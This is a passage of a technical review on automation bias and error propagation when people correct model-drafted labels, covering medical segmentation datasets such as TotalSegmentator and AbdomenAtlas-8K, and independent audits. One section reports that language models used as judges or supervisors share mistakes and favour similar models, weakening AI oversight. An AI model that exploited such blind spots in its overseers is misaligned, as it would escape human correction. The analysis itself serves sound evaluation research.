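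In the first phase, three senior specialists marked four kinds of lesion by hand on 51 photographs. The lesions were microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages, and two kinds of pale spot called hard exudates and cotton-wool spots. In the second phase, one of the specialists and two junior colleagues corrected a U-Net's masks on 16 of the same photographs. They erased false lesions and drew real ones the network had missed.

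By hand, the specialists agreed very little. The average intersection over union (IoU) between two specialists' masks was 0.16, and 38% of the lesions were marked by only one of them. When the readers corrected the network's masks, the average IoU was 0.71. About 90% of the lesions in the final masks came from the network, and the readers hardly changed them:

| Lesions in the three readers' final masks | Number |
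|---|---|
| From the network, border unchanged | 444 |
| From the network, border edited | 4 |
| Drawn by a reader | 49 |

The senior reader drew 20 of the new lesions as haemorrhages, roughly doubling the number in the network's masks, while the two juniors together drew only one. The senior reader had also marked about four times as many haemorrhages per photograph as the other two when working by hand, so starting from the network's draft didn't remove this reader's strong tendency to mark them.

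One explanation for the higher agreement is that the masks were better. The hand-drawn borders rarely followed visible edges, and the specialists had never trained to draw lesions pixel by pixel. Many lesions were drawn exactly 10 pixels wide because that was the software's default brush width. A network's borders could well be more precise.

The readers may instead have agreed because they started from the same mask. Two people who leave a border unchanged will agree on it perfectly, wherever it lies. When the readers made their own decisions, they agreed much less. No two of them drew the same new lesion. Between them, they deleted 37 of the network's lesions, but two or more readers deleted the same lesion in only nine cases.

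The network marked cotton-wool spots badly, and the readers removed 13 of its 14 proposals. Their agreement on where the spots were, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58, not far above the 0.40 for hand-drawn masks. It was much higher for microaneurysms (0.99) and exudates (0.94), where they kept most of the network's proposals.

Most of the increase in agreement therefore probably came from the shared draft. The masks were not necessarily less accurate, since the draft may have been good. The study had no independent reference, and Lepetit-Aimon and colleagues say they did not evaluate bias from the draft or excessive trust in it. The change of readers may also have affected the result. Comparing the senior reader's hand-drawn and corrected masks of the same 16 photographs would be a more direct test, and the published data would allow it.

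That matters because agreement rose in the prostate study while accuracy against the panel fell. *Deep learning multi-organ segmentation for whole mouse cryo-images* shows how easy it is to confuse agreement with accuracy. Two analysts agreed more on the organs of three mice when they edited a network's masks than when they drew by hand. The paper treats the more experienced analyst's masks as the truth and concludes that the other analyst became more accurate. But both had edited the same draft, so its errors could have remained in both sets of masks.

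*Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* originally tested its model against masks that experts had made by correcting the model's output. The researchers recognised this problem and later relabelled those results as AI-assisted. Two experts also outlined 18 cases from empty masks without seeing the model's predictions.

### Which faults reviewers correct

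Reviewers can leave borders unchanged even when no model is involved. For *Structured crowdsourcing enables convolutional segmentation of histology images*, Amgad, Elfandy and colleagues (2019) recruited 25 people, mostly medical students, to outline tissue in images of 151 breast cancers. Senior pathologists then corrected the outlines. Everyone also outlined a separate set of images without feedback, which shows how much students and seniors differed when working independently.

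The table gives median disagreement, calculated as 1 minus the Dice score.

| Tissue | Students and seniors working separately | Outlines before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Connective tissue | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Areas rich in immune cells | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Dead tissue | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The seniors hardly changed the tumour outlines, although their own outlines of other tumours differed noticeably from the students', mostly at the border. They made much larger changes to some rarer structures, such as blood vessels and glandular secretions, and often added difficult kinds of tissue that the students had left out.

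A plausible explanation is that the seniors tolerated student borders that a colleague might have drawn, since two seniors working separately produced tumour outlines that differed by 0.13. But the two columns come from different images, and the students had received feedback on the images that the seniors corrected. Some of the corrected images had also been assigned to pathologists from the start.

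Researchers can insert errors to test whether people catch them. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, reviewers checked automatically generated radiotherapy plans. In one inserted error, the plan's coverage of the target didn't match the prescription. Half of the physicists noticed this without a checklist, and all did with one. None of the less experienced residents noticed it without the checklist, and 17% did with it. The physicists could evidently recognise the error once prompted to look for it, but most residents apparently needed more experience.

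People who aren't trained to check outlines can miss every error in them. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues report high detection rates for key steps in an automated planning process. But the staff who uploaded and approved the outlines had no training in checking them, and they caught no errors.

Reviewers catch some subtle border errors. In *Comparison between artificial intelligence-based and manual organ delineations*, observers noticed small faults near organ boundaries and where the rectum meets the colon. A small number of edits doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. In *A Clinically-Compatible Workflow for Computer-Aided Assessment of Brain Disease Activity*, one expert added only one multiple sclerosis lesion to the software's proposals and saved more time than the other two experts. The researchers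 worried about overreliance on the software, but this expert performed better with it on average.

Changes over time may be more informative. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists, warns that a rise in the same model's Dice score while people spend less time adjusting its masks may be a sign of automation bias. If the score compares the model's masks with the corrected ones, it could rise because reviewers are changing less. Easier scans would have the same effect, so this pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bias.

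To learn why a reviewer left an error uncorrected, researchers would need to know what the reviewer looked at and thought. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes using eye-tracking glasses to record where physicians looked when they received safe or unsafe AI recommendations in a simulated ward. The same method could show whether someone correcting a mask never looked at a faulty border or examined it and left it alone. Asking the person to redraw that border without the mask could help distinguish tolerance from anchoring.

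### When people correct labels instead of outlines

Researchers can more easily count how often a person switches to the model's answer when that answer is a label, such as a diagnosis or a number. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, then did so again two weeks later with AI advice. An answer counted as automation bias only if the person was right at first and then wrong after receiving wrong advice.

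*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 percentages that medical experts estimated with AI help. The experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% mark in only 67 cases. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of all the estimates. The rate must be higher among cases where the advice was wrong, because the 560 also include cases where it was right. But people's estimates can vary from one occasion to the next, so the AI's advice may not have caused every switch. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

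The apparent benefit of advice can also depend on whose labels count as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a classifier's help. The researchers had trained the classifier on labels from the public collection that supplied the X-rays. Measured against that collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose significantly with the classifier's help, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

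A panel of three radiologists and trainees then graded the images independently and considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant. If the classifier had learned mistakes in the collection's labels, students who followed it would have received credit for repeating them. But the result is only weak evidence of such an effect, because the second comparison used about half as many images and the panel members often disagreed before their discussion. Baltay and colleagues also acknowledge that the panel may have graded more severely.

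In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger randomised experiment on a task closer to text labelling. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports and check ten suggested values. The participants thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had scripted them. The researchers varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether correcting an error required extra work, and whether people could earn a bonus for accuracy.

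When corrections required extra work, participants made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, surveyed at least a week earlier. Sceptical participants caught more errors, while those who viewed automation favourably relied on it too much.

Anyone could catch these errors by comparing the suggested number with the table. Some participants may have noticed an error and accepted it to avoid extra work, which is closer to tolerance than to anchoring. A plausible error by a real language model could be harder to catch, especially if the reviewer has no table to check it against. The experiment also gave everyone suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers.

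Beck and colleagues cite earlier research by Fort and Sagot in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected automatic labels than when they labelled from scratch. Corrected labels could therefore contain fewer errors overall and still be worse for training a student model, if more of the remaining errors were ones it could learn.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted towards those the model had suggested. These were opinions rather than factual labels, so the shift doesn't show that anyone became less accurate. But if something similar happens when people check a model's answers, asking the same reviewers again later may not reveal what they would have answered on their own.

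## Repeated rounds of model labelling, correction and retraining

When people correct a network's masks, any errors they leave become training data for the next network. Dataset builders often repeat this process many times:

1. Experts outline a few scans by hand.
2. A network trains on those outlines.
3. The network draws masks for more scans.
4. Experts correct the masks.
5. A network trains on the corrected masks, and the process starts again from step 3.

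Dreizin and colleagues point out that each batch takes less time to correct than the last because a better network makes fewer errors. They also warn of automation bias. Bootstrapping between language models is much the same loop, except that nobody corrects the labels.

### How much of an error survives

Suppose a network copies a share r of a systematic error in its training masks, and reviewers then remove a share c of what it copied. Each round multiplies the error by r(1 − c), so the share left after t rounds is

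(r(1 − c))^t

If the network copies the whole error (r = 1), the outcome depends only on the reviewers:

| Share removed in each round (c) | Left after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The physicians who corrected bladder-cancer targets left about 70% of a draft's error, so c = 0.3. At that rate, a few rounds would remove most of an error. But an error that reviewers never correct stays at full size however many rounds are run.

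An error can also fade without anyone noticing. With r = 0.9 and no correction, 59% of it remains after five rounds. Errors can also grow, as when training on automatic breast tumour masks amplified the masks' age-related differences in quality. With r = 1.1 and no correction, an error would grow by 61% in five rounds.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice. One is that each round can add new errors. If a round adds an amount n, the error eventually settles at

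n / (1 − r(1 − c))

provided that r(1 − c) is below 1. For example, suppose each new network draws borders another 0.1 mm too far in, and 90% of the existing error survives each round. The error then approaches 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 mm, even if the first masks were perfect. If all of the existing error survives, it grows by 0.1 mm every round and never settles.

The share of errors that reviewers remove also depends on the size of the error, since they may fix large leaks but tolerate small border errors. If so, accuracy should rise quickly at first and stall once only small errors remain.

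How the corrections are spread also matters. Fully correcting a tenth of the masks removes as much error overall as removing a tenth of the error from every mask, but it leaves the whole error in the other nine-tenths, and a network that learns the majority pattern might copy nearly all of it. Finally, the images change between rounds, and scans from a new hospital can introduce errors that earlier reviewers never saw or make an old error easier to spot.

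### Three datasets built this way

TotalSegmentator is the best-known example of this loop. *AbdomenAtlas-8K* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used it on a larger scale and sent a radiologist only the scans most likely to contain errors. *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks* (Rojas-Pizarro, Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues, 2026) used it to outline tumours and enlarged lymph nodes at a hospital in Chile.

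| | TotalSegmentator | AbdomenAtlas-8K | Chilean tumour dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | 1,204 | 8,448 | 58 |
| Who corrected the masks | annotators supervised by two physicians | one senior radiologist, then two juniors | residents, then two radiologists |
| Share corrected | all reviewed; number changed not reported | about 5%, plus 55 scans in a final check | all training masks reviewed; number changed not reported |
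| Source of the test masks | the same loop | a separate hospital dataset | drawn from scratch |
| Average Dice score | 0.943 | 0.878 after two rounds | 0.88 after three rounds |

The Dice scores aren't comparable, because the structures differ and so do the test masks.

### TotalSegmentator and its test set

Some of TotalSegmentator's errors may come from earlier models. Wasserthal and colleagues used public models to draft the first masks of the abdominal organs, ribs, vertebrae, lung lobes and several chest structures, so any systematic error in those models could have entered the masks.

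The heart chambers are hard to see on scans without contrast agent (a dye that makes blood vessels and organs stand out), so the team transferred existing masks from contrast scans to well-aligned scans without contrast. A network trained on both kinds of scan then drafted the heart masks. The drafts therefore drew on information that a reviewer looking only at the scan without contrast wouldn't have had.

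The final network still often made mistakes with the heart chambers on such scans. It also missed parts of the colon and the iliac vessels, which supply the pelvis and legs, and confused neighbouring ribs or vertebrae. Physicians normally identify a rib by counting from the top, so when a scan shows only some of the ribs, they may not know which rib they are looking at either. The team excluded 40 scans in which the annotator couldn't outline some structures, for example because disease had distorted them. The published accuracy therefore doesn't cover some of the cases that reviewers found hardest.

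A more basic problem is that the team did not set aside the 65 test scans until annotators had corrected the network's drafts for the whole collection. The training and test masks could therefore share any error that the annotators left in the drafts.

Suppose the drafts put every border a distance e too far in, and annotators remove a share c of the error everywhere. The final network copies a share r of what remains in its training masks:

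- error in the test masks: (1 − c)e
- error in the network's masks: r(1 − c)e
- difference that the test measures: (1 − r)(1 − c)e

If the test masks contain the same error and the network copies it in full, the measured error is zero, however large the real error is. For example, the masks might place the border of a round tumour with a 10 mm radius 1 mm too far in. A network that copies this error scores 1.0 against the test masks but 0.84 against the true outline. A network that draws the true outline scores 0.84 on the test, so a developer using the test to choose between them would pick the one that copies the error.

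Wasserthal and colleagues argue that their design minimised bias because the final network was independent of the earlier ones. They trained it from scratch, without the test scans. This prevents it from memorising the test masks, but it could still learn a bias that the training and test masks share. They also argue that purely manual test masks would have introduced a greater bias because their style would differ from that of the training masks. This concern is reasonable, since networks do learn annotation styles. But a lower score on manual masks could also reflect a real error, and we can't tell a harmless style from a mistake using a test made from the same drafts.

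The team ran one outside comparison, using 30 scans from Vanderbilt University that came with their own public labels. They compared TotalSegmentator with a network of the same design trained on the Vanderbilt data. The Dice scores cover only the structures that both networks outline.

| Network | On TotalSegmentator's test set | On the Vanderbilt scans |
|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator | 0.932 | 0.849 |
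| Trained on Vanderbilt data | 0.871 | 0.839 |

TotalSegmentator's lead shrinks from 0.061 on its own test set to 0.010 on the other hospital's. Shared labelling errors could explain part of this drop, but so could differences in labelling style or in the scans. The two collections are also not fully independent, because a model trained on the Vanderbilt labels produced some of TotalSegmentator's first-draft labels.

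Qu and colleagues make a related criticism. A single type of network, nnU-Net, produced most of TotalSegmentator's labels, so they expect benchmarks based on those labels to favour nnU-Net over other designs. They cite other researchers who observed this pattern. However, nnU-Net does well on many datasets, so outperforming other designs on TotalSegmentator is weak evidence of bias.

A later paper, *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024), reports a Dice score of 0.970 for the CT model on a test set of 89 scans. Because this test set is larger than the earlier one, it is hard to tell how much the masks improved. If the test set's reference masks also began as drafts from the loop, the higher score would be weak evidence about errors that annotators always leave uncorrected.

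Any such errors could now be widespread. *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026) describes running TotalSegmentator on 126,088 CT series from 26,194 people to add organ masks to a public collection. A network trained on those masks could learn TotalSegmentator's errors even if its developers never used TotalSegmentator.

### Sending experts where the networks disagree

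*AbdomenAtlas-8K* combines scans from 16 public datasets, most of which had labels for only some organs. Qu and colleagues wanted every scan to have masks of the spleen, liver, kidneys, stomach, gallbladder, pancreas, aorta and inferior vena cava (the large vein that returns blood from the lower body).

Three networks of different designs outlined the organs. For each voxel and organ, the researchers then calculated an attention score, which is the sum of three terms:

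- **Inconsistency:** the standard deviation of the three networks' probabilities
- **Uncertainty:** the average of −p log p, where p is each network's probability
- **Overlap:** 1 if the networks assign the voxel to more than one organ, and 0 otherwise

The following example assumes no overlap:

| Probabilities that a voxel belongs to the liver | Inconsistency | Uncertainty | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
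| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The researchers added up the scores for each scan and sent about the top 5% to a radiologist with more than 15 years of experience, who corrected the masks with the high-scoring regions highlighted. They then retrained the model on the updated labels, ran it on all the scans again and made a new list. They planned to stop once the scan at the top of the list needed no correction.

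This saves a lot of work because most scans had low scores. The researchers estimated that correcting a scan takes 15 minutes, so correcting 400 takes 100 hours, compared with about 2,100 hours for all 8,448. Their claim that the whole method was 533 times as fast as manual work is less convincing. They assumed an hour per organ, or eight hours per scan, but the two annotators they timed averaged just under four.

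The second row of the example shows the weakness. All three networks are confident that the voxel is liver, so the score is 0.01 whether they are right or wrong. If they all make the same confident mistake on every scan, that mistake doesn't move any scan up the list. The stopping rule would also be met with the error still in every mask.

Averaging the networks' masks, as Qu and colleagues did for the final labels, doesn't correct shared errors either. If three networks place a border 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 mm too far in, the average is still 1.0 mm too far in. The networks differ from one another by at most 0.4 mm, so judging the error by their disagreement makes it seem much smaller than it is.

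Using different designs makes shared errors less likely only if the errors come from the design. Two of the three networks trained on the same 2,100 scans, and the third, an nnU-Net, trained on 47 scans from one of the public datasets. An error in labels that all three learned from could appear in all their masks.

The researchers tested the attention scores on 1,000 scans from Johns Hopkins Hospital that already had masks. On average, the scores flagged 93% of the regions where the networks were wrong, and 81% of the flagged regions were real errors. For the liver, they flagged only 74% of the errors, although this was the organ the networks outlined most accurately. Perhaps the networks had already agreed on the easy parts of the liver, and a larger share of the remaining errors were common to all of them. The test only counts regions, so it doesn't show whether the missed errors were alike.

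In a final check, two radiologists with three years of experience looked through every scan and changed the masks in 55, less than 1%. The selection may have caught nearly all the serious errors, or the two may have overlooked or tolerated some that it missed. The published time budget covers the senior radiologist's corrections and the computing but not this check, so it doesn't show how closely the junior radiologists looked.

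In another comparison, Qu and colleagues asked two annotators to modify the networks' masks on 17 scans. Each annotator agreed more with the networks than with the other annotator. This does not establish that the networks were as good as people, because one would expect the same result if both annotators started from the networks' masks. Suppose one changes 100 voxels and the other changes a different 100. Each annotator's mask then differs from the network's in 100 voxels and from the other annotator's in 200, even if every change was correct.

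### Accuracy from one round to the next

Qu and colleagues measured progress by training networks on the labels before any correction, after one round and after two. They tested all three on 1,000 Johns Hopkins scans, whose masks came from outside the correction loop. They also measured normalised surface Dice, which is roughly the share of the predicted border that lies within 1 mm of the reference border.

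| Structure | Dice score (%): before, after 1 round, after 2 | Surface Dice (%): before, after 1 round, after 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 72.3, 82.9, 83.7 | 55.6, 63.8, 64.2 |
| Inferior vena cava | 76.1, 77.2, 78.6 | 52.3, 63.6, 54.5 |
| Liver | 95.5, 95.7, 95.8 | 64.3, 63.9, 62.8 |
| Gallbladder | 82.4, 79.8, 81.7 | 59.2, 54.3, 55.6 |
| Pancreas | 79.4, 80.1, 79.2 | 51.5, 52.6, 51.6 |
| Average of all nine (each kidney separate) | 86.0, 87.2, 87.8 | 59.7, 60.6, 60.7 |

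The aorta improved most, but almost all of the gain came in the first round, which cut its distance from a perfect Dice score by 38%, from 27.7 points to 17.1. The second round cut it only to 16.3, whereas another 38% reduction would have brought it to about 10.6. This fits with reviewers quickly fixing the obvious errors and leaving the rest, although some of the remaining difference could come from where each hospital draws the border.

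The average surface score rose by only one point over two rounds, and the liver's surface score fell slightly while its Dice score rose. The changes are small compared with the variation between scans, so they don't prove that the borders got worse. But they give little sign that the loop was correcting small border errors.

The aorta also shows how the rules for combining labels can preserve an error. In another test on Johns Hopkins scans, four networks of different designs trained on *AbdomenAtlas-8K* scored 73–74% on the aorta, probably so close together because they had learned from the same labels. The same designs scored 84–88% when trained on Johns Hopkins's own masks, though these had the advantage of matching the test set's style. Qu and colleagues blame inconsistent aorta labels in the public datasets. Their procedure always kept an original public label over the radiologist's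 correction, so the loop could not replace the inconsistent ones. It is unclear why the aorta scores in the round-by-round test were about 10 points higher.

Some later networks trained on a version of AbdomenAtlas 1.0 with improved labels for the aorta and kidneys. According to *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), AbdomenAtlas 1.0 contains 5,195 scans after removing duplicates found in more than one public dataset. A duplicate can contaminate a test in a simpler way than a shared draft, because a network may be tested on a scan it trained on.

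The dataset has also grown. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes a release with 9,262 scans and 251,323 masks, made with the help of ten radiologists. Public datasets had supplied only about 39,000 masks for those scans, so networks and radiologists together produced the great majority. *AbdomenAtlas* (2024) describes a still larger version with 20,460 scans. Radiologists first outlined 5,246 of them by hand, then corrected a network's masks for the rest. Starting with so many manual masks reduces the influence of earlier networks, but any consistent habit of the radiologists would still enter the training data.

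### A tumour dataset with masks drawn from scratch

Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues kept their test masks separate from the loop. They assigned 14 patients to training and eight to testing. For the training scans, a radiology resident drew a box around each tumour, and MedSAM drafted a mask from it. Residents corrected the draft, and one of two expert radiologists finalised it. For the test scans, the two radiologists outlined every tumour without a draft and settled their differences by discussion.

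After each batch, the team retrained MedSAM on all the masks corrected so far. They started from its original parameters each time, so an error could pass from one round to the next only through the masks.

| Round | Training scans | Average Dice score | Score that 95% of outlines exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MedSAM | 0 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

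As with the aorta, nearly all of the improvement came in the first round, and the worst outlines improved most. The later rounds almost tripled the number of training scans without a visible gain. The corrections may have stopped removing the remaining errors, or the model may have agreed with radiologists nearly as well as they agree with each other. The team may also have limited how much MedSAM could learn by retraining only the part that draws the mask.

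Rojas-Pizarro and colleagues write that the drafts needed fewer corrections with each round. If the residents did make fewer changes in the second and third rounds, when accuracy on the separate test set had stopped rising, they may have become more willing to accept the drafts. The dataset paper doesn't give the number of corrections per round, so this is only a possibility.

The radiologists who drew the masks for the separate test set also finalised the training masks, so any mistaken belief they held about where tumours end could affect both. The team also used the test set to decide whether to update the model and which of several trained versions to keep, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

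The test can't reveal missed tumours either, because the researchers gave MedSAM a box around each tumour, taken from the reference mask. If the resident overlooked a tumour in a training scan, it would get no box and therefore no draft, and it would be missing from the masks unless someone noticed it later. Further rounds of retraining would not change MedSAM's score on this test, however many tumours were missing.

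None of the three projects tracked a specific error, such as a border 1 mm too far in, from round to round. *AbdomenAtlas-8K* comes closest, with a pair of images in which a network leaves out part of the stomach before retraining and outlines all of it afterwards. This is only one example, and the average Dice score for the stomach rose by less than a point over the two rounds. The aorta scores combine every kind of mistake, so they can't show which ones the radiologist removed and which the network copied. To estimate r and c separately, researchers would have to save each mask before and after correction and compare both versions with an independent reference in every round.

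## Detecting an error that the labels, reviewers and models share

Li and Cai prove that a developer without an independent reference can't, in general, find shared errors by collecting more scans or questions, running several models on them and looking for inconsistencies. In their example, two sets of correct answers are compatible with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students. The student is worse than its supervisor under one set and better under the other.

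### Two truths behind the same labels

Suppose each input has three independent properties, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can represent u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 scores every input as 2u + z + v, so by the projection identity its student learns 2u + z. The true score is either u/2 + v or −u/2 − v.

The average square of au + bz + cv is a² + b² + c², which gives these errors:

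| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 1.5u + z | 2.5u + z + 2v |
| Supervisor 1's squared error | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25 |
| Student's error | 1.5u + z − v | 2.5u + z + v |
| Student's squared error | 2.25 + 1 + 1 = 4.25 | 6.25 + 1 + 1 = 8.25 |
| Effect of training on the labels | error rises by 1 | error falls by 3 |

The student drops v in both cases. Under the first truth, the supervisor's v was correct, so dropping it adds 1 to the squared error. Under the second, the supervisor's v has the wrong sign, which adds 4 to the squared error, and dropping v reduces this to 1. More unlabelled inputs would only produce more labels that fit both truths equally well.

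A second supervisor that makes the same error doesn't help detect it. Supervisor 2 scores inputs as −2u + z − v, so the two supervisors differ by 4u + 2v, whichever truth holds. The difference doesn't contain z, the error that both supervisors make and both students inherit, because subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever they share, right or wrong. Averaging the scores doesn't remove z either, because every weighted average still contains all of it. Sending experts the scans on which networks disagree likewise misses the errors that the networks share.

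In this example, a single correct label on an input with u = v = 1 would show which truth holds, because the true score is 1.5 under one and −1.5 under the other. One label is enough only because there are two possible truths.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Comparing models can still expose errors that they don't share, so it matters how similar their mistakes are. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduced a measure called CAPA, which corrects for this:

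CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA's expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they were independent and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. For two models with 90% accuracy, 80% agreement would give a CAPA of about −0.07, because it is slightly less than expected by chance. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that slightly favour different options still count as similar.

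The earlier finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes is based on CAPA. The researchers compared each model with others of similar accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise in CAPA, and the rise was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

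| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

A model from another company may not provide an independent check. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

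These two studies partly use the same leaderboard, so they aren't fully independent. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain some of the trend. Where the key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same right answer and be marked wrong for it. This would affect the best models most, because they make few real mistakes.

Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still tended to share more wrong answers than this baseline predicted. The excess was about half as large for pairs whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns, as measured with a compression program. A developer could use this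 measure to choose less similar models without correct labels, but even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than predicted. The baseline also partly discounts errors that all the models make, so a small excess doesn't rule them out.

A vote won't reveal a mistake that the models share, whatever the cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one.

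### Similar models as teachers and judges

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students in weak-to-strong training gained more from supervisors whose mistakes differed from their own. This is only a correlation, because the researchers could not make models less similar without also affecting their abilities. Training raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, while a student that combined everything the ceiling model and the supervisor got right would have reached 89.2%.

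Similarity between models also distorts evaluation. In another experiment from the same paper, nine language models judged answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

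Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge accepts wrong answers that match its own and rejects correct ones that differ. A judge that shares a supervisor's mistake will therefore mark down a student that has learned to avoid it.

### An audit with 32 scans

A small independent reference set can reveal an error that no comparison between models would. In the earlier example, a network draws the border of an organ with a 60 mm radius 1 mm too far in, so it underestimates the organ's volume by about 5%. An auditor picks scans at random and asks experts to outline the organ without seeing the network's mask, which could influence where they draw the border. For each scan, the auditor records the percentage difference between the network's volume and the experts'.

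The differences vary from scan to scan because both the network and the experts make random errors. If s is the standard deviation of the differences and d is the average error the audit should detect, the number of scans it needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting an average error of size d. With s = 10% and d = 5%, n is (2.8 × 2)² = 31.4, so the audit needs about 32 scans. Detecting an average error of 2.5% would take about 126 scans, and 1% would take about 784.

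This error would be hard to notice one scan at a time. If the differences follow a bell curve, the network's volume is larger than the experts' in about 31% of scans, even though it is too small on average.

An audit that finds no error may have missed one. With 32 scans, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the measured average, so if the network's volumes are 1% too small in the sample, they could still be 4.5% too small overall.

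### Measuring the direction of an error

The auditor records whether each volume is too large or too small because the average Dice score doesn't show this. The average would be nearly the same for a network that draws every border of the 60 mm organ 1 mm too far in as for one that draws half of them 1 mm too far in and half 1 mm too far out.

| Network | Average Dice score | Average volume error |
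|---|---|---|
| All borders too far in | 0.975 | −4.9% |
| Half in, half out | 0.975 | +0.1% |

The first network's error is consistent enough for a new network to learn, but a new network can learn the second network's error only if something in the images predicts the direction of that error.

Volume measurements can also miss errors. If a network shifts the whole outline 1 mm to the left, the volume doesn't change. The average border offset (the signed distance between the two borders) is also close to zero, because the outline is too far out on the left and too far in on the right. The auditor would have to measure the offset separately on each side.

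Small lesions need a separate count because missing them may barely change the Dice score or the total volume. If a patient has one tumour of 20 mm radius and five of 3 mm, a network that outlines the large tumour perfectly but misses the other five gets a Dice score of 0.99 and underestimates the total volume by less than 2%.

Even a perfect result can be misleading if the sample is small. A network that finds all 60 small lesions in an audit could still be missing about 5% of such lesions, because a network with that miss rate would find all 60 about one time in 20. The uncertainty is greater if many of the lesions come from the same few patients.

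### Why subgroups need their own samples

An average can also hide an error that affects only some patients. Suppose a network outlines an organ correctly in adults but draws it 20% too small in children, who account for a tenth of the scans. The average error is only 2%, and a random sample of 32 scans would contain about three children, so the audit would usually miss the problem.

The sample may contain no examples of rarer groups. If a group accounts for 1% of scans, there is a 72% chance that 32 random scans include none from that group. Li and Cai show that randomly chosen clean labels can leave large errors undetected in rare kinds of input, even when they work well for common ones.

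The auditor therefore has to sample important subgroups separately. With the same variation between scans, detecting a 5% error in children takes about 32 scans of children. Showing that the error differs by 5 percentage points between children and adults takes about 63 scans from each group, because both averages are uncertain. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the auditor tests ten error-free groups, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have an error.

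### Correcting a border with one clean image

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations*, go further and use clean masks to correct the error. They train a network on the flawed masks, then measure the average offset between its borders and the correct ones on a few validation images. They then move the border in all the training masks to compensate and train the network again. They claim that a single clean validation image is enough.

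One model of how annotators make mistakes distorts the true border in many small steps. At each step, the border either expands or shrinks, and each pixel along it has a fixed chance of moving. If expansion is more likely than shrinkage, the masks tend to be too large. The probabilities are the same for every image, so under this model a single offset describes the bias in the whole collection, and one image could in principle reveal it.

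The researchers tested the method on 247 chest images with three kinds of artificial error. The table gives Dice scores in percent, averaged over the lungs, heart and collarbones.

| Error in the training masks | Best of seven other methods | Spatial correction |
|---|---|---|
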